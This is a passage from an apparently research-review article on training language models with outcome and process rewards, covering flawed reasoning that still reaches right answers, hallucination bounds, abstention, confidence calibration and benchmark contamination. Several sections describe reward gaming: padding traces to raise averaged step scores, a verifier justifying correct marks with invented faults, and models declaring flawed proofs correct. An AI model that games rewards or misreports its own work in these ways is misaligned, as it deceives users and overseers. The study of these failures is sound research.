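They trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, using the ordinary outcome reward for the mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These gains combine the effect of FSPO with the effect that any training on this data would have.

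Li and Ng's ablations, which removed parts of the method, better isolate the effect of the reward. One version used GRPO with only the answer reward, and another used the combined reward R without adjusting the advantage for each sentence. FSPO outperformed both on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. This suggests that it matters which sentences receive credit, not just whether the combined reward includes factuality. FSPO's traces were about as long as GRPO's but had higher factuality scores, in part because FSPO trains the model to raise those scores.

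Adding factual questions improved HaluEval-QA accuracy up to 2,000 questions but not beyond, and with 8,000 the model became worse at mathematics. The method also depends on having suitable passages, because a true statement that they don't mention scores 0. A sentence that tries out a false hypothesis to reject it might score −1.

### Removing an error and causing it

Li and Ng present FSPO as the solution to a problem that outcome rewards create. Its success doesn't show that outcome rewards cause the problem, because a process reward can also remove errors that the model already made before reinforcement learning.

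Suppose the share of flawed reasoning is 30% after outcome training and 10% after process training. Outcome training created or amplified the errors if the starting model's share was 10%, but only preserved them if it was already 30%, in which case the process reward removed two-thirds of them. The trained models differ by 20 points either way, so we can't distinguish the two cases without the starting model's share.

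Uesato and colleagues report that figure for their fine-tuned model, and outcome training barely changed it. Li and Ng's claim depends on whether plain GRPO scored below the 48.0% that Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored on HaluEval-QA before training. FSPO did better than GRPO, but that doesn't test the claim.

A process reward also tends to bring new information into training. FSPO's checking model used Wikipedia passages, which a plain answer check doesn't, so some of the benefit may come from the extra information rather than from judging the steps. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers is an exception, because it reduced trace error without any human labels for the steps.

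If a process reward doesn't improve the traces, that also doesn't rule out the outcome reward as the cause of their flaws, because the process reward may have been a bad one.

### A process reward that gave worse traces

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO, varying only the reward. The process reward was the fraction of steps whose calculated value matched a step in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions but assessed the traces for only 45.

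| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference | Average difference in length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.1% | 56% | 79% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 |

Process-only training gave the best accuracy and the fewest valid traces. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that it produced more valid steps and traces closer to the reference length, but their results show the reverse. According to GPT-4o's classification of the errors, process-trained models often contradicted themselves, while outcome-trained models more often made mistakes in derivation or arithmetic.

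Accuracy is good because a reward for matching the steps of a reference solution also rewards the answer, which is usually in the last step, and gives partial credit along the way. The reward doesn't check the words around the numbers, so a contradictory explanation can get full marks. A valid solution that uses different steps may also get little credit.

It is harder to explain why process-only training lowered the share of matching steps, which it was supposed to raise. The reward may have divided the number of matches by the number of steps in the reference solution instead of the model's own trace. Unnecessary steps would then not lower the reward until the length penalty began. The paper's formula gives the denominator only as "total steps", which could mean either.

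With 45 questions, the validity figures correspond to 18 valid traces for the outcome reward and 10 for the process reward, a gap that could be chance. The gap between the process reward and the mixture, which had 27 valid traces, is much larger, even though these two rewards are nearly the same. Perhaps a small outcome term keeps the model from wandering, or perhaps results vary a lot between runs, which Palandye and colleagues couldn't check because they trained each version once. Another odd result is that a mixture with only 10% process reward reached 49.3% accuracy, worse than either reward alone.

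The base model is also hard to compare with the trained models. Its accuracy was measured when it answered directly, so part of the rise after training may come simply from writing out steps. The validity figures include traces with wrong answers, so the fall from 56% to 40% under the outcome reward doesn't show that a larger share of right answers came from flawed reasoning.

### Using process scores to filter rollouts

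Process rewards usually come from a learned model that scores each reasoning step. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged such scores over each response and added the result to the outcome reward. The model trained this way learned to write long, repetitive traces and was less accurate than a model trained with the outcome reward alone.

A model can raise its average step score by adding safe steps, without fixing a faulty one. Suppose three steps score 0.9 and a faulty one scores 0.1, for an average of 0.70. If the model adds six safe restatements that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.82 and the faulty step is still there. Using the lowest step score instead would prevent this, but a model could then learn to leave out any step that might score badly, as happened in Ding and colleagues' experiment with rewards for steps before the first error.

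Ye and colleagues therefore used the step scores only to select training examples. Their method, the process consistency filter (PROF), has the model generate more rollouts than training will use. PROF separates the rollouts with right answers from those with wrong answers and ranks each group by average step score. It keeps the highest-scoring rollouts from the right-answer group and either the lowest-scoring or a random selection from the wrong-answer group, taking as close to equal numbers from each as possible. GRPO then trains the model on these rollouts with the outcome reward.

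PROF also discards right-answer rollouts with only one step or too many. A flawed positive that the filter removes produces no update, whereas FAPO can give it a negative advantage. Training still favors reasoning that scores well, because high-scoring right answers are more likely to stay in the training set, but a higher score no longer increases the reward itself.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

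| Starting model | Outcome reward | Added step scores | PROF, ranking right answers only | PROF, ranking both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the scores hurt the Llama model most. The scorer came from the Qwen family, so it had probably been trained on less text in Llama's style. PROF with both groups ranked also did slightly worse than the plain outcome reward on Llama.

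The filter removes only some of the flawed responses. Ye and colleagues had Claude check about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and found flaws in 26.3% of the right-answer responses. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping a random half would have removed about 50%. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining responses were still flawed.

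After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct-answer responses from the outcome-trained model and 6% of those from the PROF model. The 26.3% measured before training came from different test problems, so the drop doesn't establish that the outcome reward removed most of the flawed reasoning by itself and PROF added little. The later problems may have been easier, which would lower the flawed share without any change in the model. Ding and colleagues tracked the share while training the same starting model and found that it stayed near 30%.

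Ye and colleagues call the reinforcement of flawed positives "outcome reward hacking", but their own formula for the expected reward suggests a milder problem. The formula is the special case of Wen and colleagues' mean reward in which valid traces always give the right answer. Valid traces therefore still have a higher expected reward than invalid ones, unless invalid traces also always give the right answer.

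Ye and colleagues also report better intermediate steps with PROF by another measure. They took traces that had reached the right answer, cut them off partway, generated eight continuations from each cutoff point and counted how many reached the right answer. Continuations of PROF's traces did so more often than continuations of GRPO's on all five tests. But a high success rate doesn't show that a step is valid, since the model may recover from a mistake.

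Many learned process rewards share this weakness. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that developers often label a training step by whether such continuations succeed, which reflects what follows the step more than the step itself. They instead train the scorer on whole traces, treating a trace as wrong if any step is wrong. Their scorer locates errors better than others trained without step labels. However, they take each trace's label from its final answer, so flawed positives are labelled as error-free, and the scorer has to learn to recognise them from data that mislabel them.

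### Training on verified proofs

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a reference, so its reward has to depend on the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score proofs and used its scores as the reward for a model that writes them. The verifier gives 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

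The verifier itself first learned from a kind of outcome reward. Experts marked a set of proofs, and the verifier earned

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's mark and s′ its own. It could therefore give a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason and still earn full reward. In effect the mark was the verifier's final answer and the list of faults was its reasoning, so a correct mark with invented faults was a flawed positive.

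Shao and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks remained just as accurate. As with Uesato and colleagues' word problems, the reasoning differed even though the results were nearly identical. The evidence is weaker here because the meta-verifier's scores were also used in the reward, and the improved verifier had additional training data.

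The proof-writing model had a similar problem. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to

R = 0.76 · (mark for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment) · (quality of the self-assessment)

provided that the response has the required format. If a proof is fatally flawed and the model says so accurately, it earns 0.24. If the model claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing. The full reward of 1 requires a correct proof and an accurate assessment of it, so the model benefits from finding and repairing its mistakes before it finishes.

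The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. These results also depend on a large search, which began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The scores show that proof rewards can work, but they don't measure how much proof rewards improve on outcome rewards, because there was no matching model trained only on final answers.

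Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a 4-billion-parameter model in *QED-Nano*. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, without removing the incorrect ones, and then trained it with GRPO. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, listing points for intermediate results, errors that earn no credit, and deductions for gaps. A smaller judge model used the scheme to mark each attempt from 0 to 7. Scores on two proof tests rose during reinforcement learning, and the final model scored 40% and 45% in a single attempt.

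Qu and colleagues call this an outcome reward because each response receives one score. In the sense used here it is a process reward, because the score depends on the quality of the argument. The terms differ because what the score measures and how training distributes it are separate choices. With one score per proof, GRPO still gives every token the same advantage, so a valid lemma in a failed proof loses probability along with the error. FSPO changes both choices by checking the sentences and giving them different advantages.

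Formal proofs allow a more reliable check. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The paper combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for its individual commands, called tactics. It counts every tactic after the first error as wrong too.

A complete Lean proof passes only if every step is valid, so even a reward for the whole proof can't reinforce an invalid step in a successful one. The tactic rewards address the other half of the credit problem by separating the valid steps at the start of a failed proof from the part that follows the error. Lean checks only the formal proof, so a model can still write false statements in ordinary language while looking for one.

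## Guessing when the answer is unknown

Rewarding valid steps helps when the model has some way to solve the problem. If the model doesn't know the answer, or the question has none, the model should abstain. Whether training encourages this depends on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the reward for a guess.

### When a guess pays

Suppose that a model's best guess is right with probability q. Under an outcome reward of 1 or 0, guessing earns q on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better however small q is. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing earns

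q − c(1 − q)

which is positive only if q > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should guess only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, it should be more than 75% sure.

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, which adds a complication. Suppose that 16 rollouts for one question include two right answers, ten wrong ones and four abstentions:

| Response | Rollouts | Advantage if wrong answers earn 0 | Advantage if wrong answers earn −1 |
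|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Average over the 12 guesses | 12 | +0.13 | −0.24 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training favours guessing on this question even though five out of six guesses are wrong, but a one-point penalty makes it favour abstention. Under the plain outcome reward, a group with no right answers produces no update, so a model doesn't learn to guess from questions it always gets wrong. It learns to guess from questions where guesses sometimes succeed, and the habit may then carry over to the questions it always gets wrong.

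### False statements from error-free text

Guessing may also start before reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads models to make some false statements even if all the training text is true, and that these errors persist because later grading gives no credit for "I don't know". The pretraining argument competes with the reinforcement learning explanation because it applies to base models, which have never received a reward, while the grading argument is a version of that explanation.

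For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the task of judging whether they are valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. A classifier sees an even mix of statements from the training distribution and random members of E, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the error rate of this classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err the probability that the model itself writes an error. Then

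err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements above the threshold, δ is the gap between the probability the model gives A and the probability of A in the training distribution.

The bound follows from the classifier's two possible mistakes, rejecting a valid statement and accepting an error. Valid statements and errors each make up half of its test, so 2·err_iiv is the training probability outside A plus the fraction of E inside A.

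- Each error inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E inside A is at most the model's probability of writing one of those errors.
- The training probability outside A is at most δ more than the model's probability outside A. That consists of the remaining errors and some valid statements, which contribute at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Adding the two parts gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the bound rearranged.

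The bound matters for facts like birthdays. Nothing about a name predicts the date, so a classifier that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Under a second theorem, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, this lowers the bound to about 19% with a billion examples and 8% with a million.

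Both theorems depend on δ being small. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches the training text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training may not keep δ small. Their paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorems therefore don't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished model.

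The theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors and that the model answers the same kinds of prompts as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these assumptions fail. The theorem about rare facts also assumes that the facts are independent and that each can be written in only one way.

*Innovation* (2026) criticizes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala for defining a fact as anything that could appear in the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 theorems avoid part of this problem because V can include true statements missing from the training text, but they still treat everything in that text as valid.

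Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework counts a biography with one false date and a biography with twenty as equal errors, and that it ignores ambiguities that depend on information outside the prompt.

A bigger limitation for reasoning traces is that most steps aren't arbitrary facts. The rules of algebra, for example, are regular, so a model can learn them, and the theorem about rare facts doesn't apply to an invalid algebra step. The general bound does apply, but it is informative only if the model is also bad at recognising such steps. The pretraining argument is therefore much stronger for invented facts in a trace than for invalid deductions.

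### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues explain why these errors survive later training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers who optimise their models for such tests will end up with models that guess.

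The proposed remedy is to put the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 22%, 26% and 52%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. If the two models knew about the same amount, o4-mini guessed on an extra 51% of the questions and got about 4% of those guesses right, which raised its accuracy by two points.

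This doesn't show that grading caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. A benchmark also affects a model only indirectly, through its developers' choices, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In RLVR the connection is much more direct, because the 0/1 score is the reward. Training experiments can test whether that reward leads to guessing.

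### Adding problems with no answer

Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, on about 40,000 competition problems from DeepScaleR. Each question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already failed to refuse most of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP before training, and its refusal rate then fell from 30% to 8%.

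They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by, for example, deleting a necessary condition or making it ambiguous. In the table, each cell gives the result of ordinary training first and the result with the replacements second:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
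| Refusals, UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Refusals, SelfAware (factual) | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| Accuracy, AMC23 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, usually with a small loss in accuracy. The losses on AMC23 are larger, but it has only 40 problems, so a drop of eight points is about three problems.

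The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%, when its average refusal rate rose to about 90%. This is probably because it almost never wrote "I don't know" at the start of training, so there were few refusals to reward. A larger share of unanswerable problems gives it more chances to refuse.

Adding unanswerable problems changed both the data and the reward the model could get for refusing, even though the reward formula was the same in both runs. The formula gives 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem and 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, so without unanswerable problems the model is never rewarded for refusing. Adding the same problems without rewarding refusals would help to separate the effects of the two changes.

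The mix also changes when guessing pays. Suppose a fraction u of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Refusing then earns u on average, while guessing earns (1 − u)q, where q is the chance of a right answer to an answerable problem. Refusing is better if

q < u/(1 − u)

This threshold is 1% when u is 0.01, 11% when u is 0.1, and 100% when u is 0.5. The real effect should be weaker because the models can partly tell the problems apart, but the results follow this pattern. Replacing 1% of the problems made little difference to refusals, while replacing 50% reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

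Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, even on factual questions. The evidence is incomplete because all the factual questions in their tests were unanswerable, and nearly all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would therefore score 100% on SelfAware. A hand check of the training data also found that about one in eight of o3-mini's modifications was faulty.

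### Changing only the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, come closer to isolating the reward. They trained models with GRPO on factual questions, using either a two-valued reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else) or a three-valued one that gives 0 for abstaining. The table shows averages over four tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

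| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| No | Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| No | Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| No | Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Yes | Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
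| Yes | Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention. When the model answered without documents, its hallucination rate rose by ten percentage points because it now answered questions it used to decline, much as o3 did on PersonQA. The share of wrong answers among those it gave hardly changed. When the model had documents, its accuracy improved so much that it hallucinated less even though it no longer abstained. An outcome reward can therefore discourage abstention and still reduce the total number of false answers.

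When the model answered without documents, the three-valued reward cut hallucinations by more than two-thirds. Compared with the two-valued reward, it lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. This is strong evidence that the reward affects guessing, because the algorithm and the starting model were the same.

Training can also cause guessing without a reward. Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers uses no reward, yet it produced the most hallucinations. If every example in the data gives an answer, a model can learn by imitation to answer every question.

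### Abstention at different stages of training

*AbstentionBench* tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It reports that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24 points on average, but this figure comes from only two models. The R1 distillation of Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Like the distilled models in Li and Ng's comparison, both reasoning models learned only by imitating example traces, so the drop can't be a direct effect of a reward.

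The benchmark also covers Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. This makes it possible to measure the effect of RLVR separately:

| Checkpoint | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After training on preferences between responses | 53% | 67% |
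| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

RLVR reduced abstention by only one or two points and changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the training may have been light. The result is compatible with the larger drops Shi and colleagues found, but shows that RLVR doesn't always have a large effect. For questions with missing context, the sharpest drop in the smaller model came during supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the fine-tuning data contained too few examples of such questions.

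### Whether the models can tell

A model might guess because training rewards guessing, or because it can't recognise that the question has no answer. In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their traces before giving a definite final answer, which suggests that failure to recognise such questions isn't the only cause. A system prompt (standing instructions before the user's question) that told the models to say "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient also increased abstention without retraining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to use that information.

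However, uncertainty in a trace is weak evidence that the model has recognised a question as unanswerable. The s1.1 model often writes "Wait" and criticises its own work, even on answerable questions. When *AbstentionBench* gave its judge model the traces as well as the final answers, the judge detected more appropriate abstentions but also raised more false alarms.

The amount of reasoning may also affect how often a model abstains. On UMWP, s1.1 abstained less often when it was allowed more reasoning. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect on o1, which abstained on science questions 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

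### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the model guess but makes it say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence s between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R = y − (s − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at s = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 10% earns 0.01 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.8.

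Some penalties for poor calibration don't work. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of about −0.19, even if the model stated its confidence accurately. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would receive 0, so the model could gain by choosing answers it knew to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets:

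| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The outcome reward alone worsened calibration on the other tests but improved it on HotpotQA, probably because accuracy there rose towards the model's already high confidence. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model trained on outcomes alone was not trained to state its confidence.

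Damani and colleagues also tested whether that model contained better information about its own errors than it expressed. A probe on its activations was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A separate model, fine-tuned to judge the finished answers, did considerably better. So some of the errors could be predicted from the text, but there is little evidence that the model's activations contained a readily accessible signal of them.

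Because p² is never negative, guessing is still always at least as good as abstaining under this reward. A developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" has to set a confidence threshold below which the system withholds the answer.

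## Experiments on data: recalled answers and imitated reasoning

Training data could lead to invalid steps if a model recalls an answer it can't derive, or if it imitates flawed solutions. Researchers test these explanations by checking what a model can recall or by changing the traces it learns from.

### Six kinds of flawed positive

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* is the most detailed study of right answers that appear from nowhere. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward on about 9,000 problems, then collected four responses to each of 170 problems from four mathematics tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students then checked the responses and sorted the flawed positives:

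| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
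| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle Steps account for 21 of the 131 cases, or 16%. Most of the others are gaps in rigour or lucky mistakes, which a model could make without knowing the answer in advance.

Even when a solution contains a Miracle Step, it can be unclear whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it. One problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and neither worked. It then tried f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 without giving a reason, checked only n = 1, and correctly declared this the only solution. The model may have remembered the pair, but these are also among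 the simplest functions to try next.

### Answering without a trace

To see whether the model could reach the answers without reasoning, the researchers had it answer without writing a trace. They used beam search, a method that keeps the most probable continuations, to get 64 candidate answers per problem. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. For problems with Miracle Steps, the right answer was among them 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other flawed positives.

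The researchers think the model memorised some of the answers in pretraining, but they also consider three other explanations. The model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems even with a trace, which counts against the problems simply being easy. Random guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on AIME, where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999 and 64 guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Finally, the researchers doubt that estimating answers from cues in the question is the main explanation, because this should work much less well on OlympiadBench, whose answers include formulas and intervals, and the model did about as well there as on AIME.

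Estimation is harder to dismiss than they suggest. For an AIME 2024 problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which memorising 809 wouldn't explain. Several other candidates are close to simple fractions of 2,024, a number problem setters often used that year: 1,012 is a half, 675 about a third and 506 a quarter. The right answer is about two-fifths. The candidates look more like rough estimates than a memorised answer.

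The gap between 83% and 63% is better evidence for recall, but it may rest on few cases. If the test used the 21 Miracle Steps in the table, a gap of 20 percentage points is only about four problems. The researchers also give no figure for right answers with sound reasoning. If that figure were also about 83%, the high rate wouldn't be specific to Miracle Steps.

The researchers acknowledge that the link to memorisation is correlational. To show that memorised answers cause the jumps, they would have had to control which answers the model saw in pretraining. They could not do this because they used a model that someone else had pretrained.

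The researchers also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems, chosen because the small model had answered each correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each model wrote one response per problem, and people checked the reasoning. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems. o4-mini also tended to leave out steps, which may have raised its rate.

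Most of the example errors from these models are omissions. In a geometry problem, all four models ignored some of the possible orders of four points on a line, and in an algebra problem GPT-5 simplified a fraction without considering that the denominator could be zero. Errors like these are weak evidence that the leading models recalled the answers.

### A rubric that penalises jumps

The researchers then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric-based reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as an explicit link between one step and the next. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce Gemini's scores, and used its score for each response as the reward. They kept the other training settings the same.

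On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 responses had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute that rise to more detailed traces, which give more chances for small mistakes.

The error counts probably overstate the improvement. They leave out every response that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Training with the rubric taught the model to earn high marks, so the counts may omit more of its flawed responses than of the other model's.

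The researchers also had people mark a sample of responses to check Gemini's judgement, and those marks suggest a smaller effect. The published counts add up to 152 flawed responses out of 403 with right answers from the outcome-trained model (38%), and 153 out of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). That difference could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions (304, compared with 251), but the flawed share of its right-answer responses may be only slightly lower.

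Gemini was also a strict judge. About a quarter of the responses it flagged as flawed were sound according to the human markers, although the paper describes such false alarms as very few. Gemini was about equally strict with both models, so its strictness shouldn't have favoured either.

Both models started from the same pretrained model. Even if Miracle Steps draw on memorised answers, the reward strongly influences whether the model uses those answers. The study doesn't show whether outcome training made Miracle Steps more common, because it gives no count for Qwen3-4B-Base before training.

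### Test problems in the pretraining data

Researchers can test for memorisation more directly by cutting off a question partway and asking the model to continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

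No amount of mathematical skill would tell a model how that question ends. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on several benchmarks, giving each model the first 60% of every problem. The table shows how often the model reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
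| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The last two tests in the table are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Together, these results are strong evidence that the older test problems were in the pretraining data, which is known as contamination. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, the family used in the Miracle Steps study, so memorisation is a more plausible explanation for that study's findings than its own test could show.

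However, the steps that accompany a memorised answer can be valid. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's responses to truncated questions often contained coherent reasoning and sometimes valid Python code. They suggest that the pretraining data included full solutions alongside the problems. A model that remembers the whole solution can write a sound trace without working anything out. An unsupported jump to the answer is more likely when the model remembers the answer but not the derivation. An outcome reward can then favour unsound traces, as in the earlier example where recall was more reliable than derivation.

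### Random rewards

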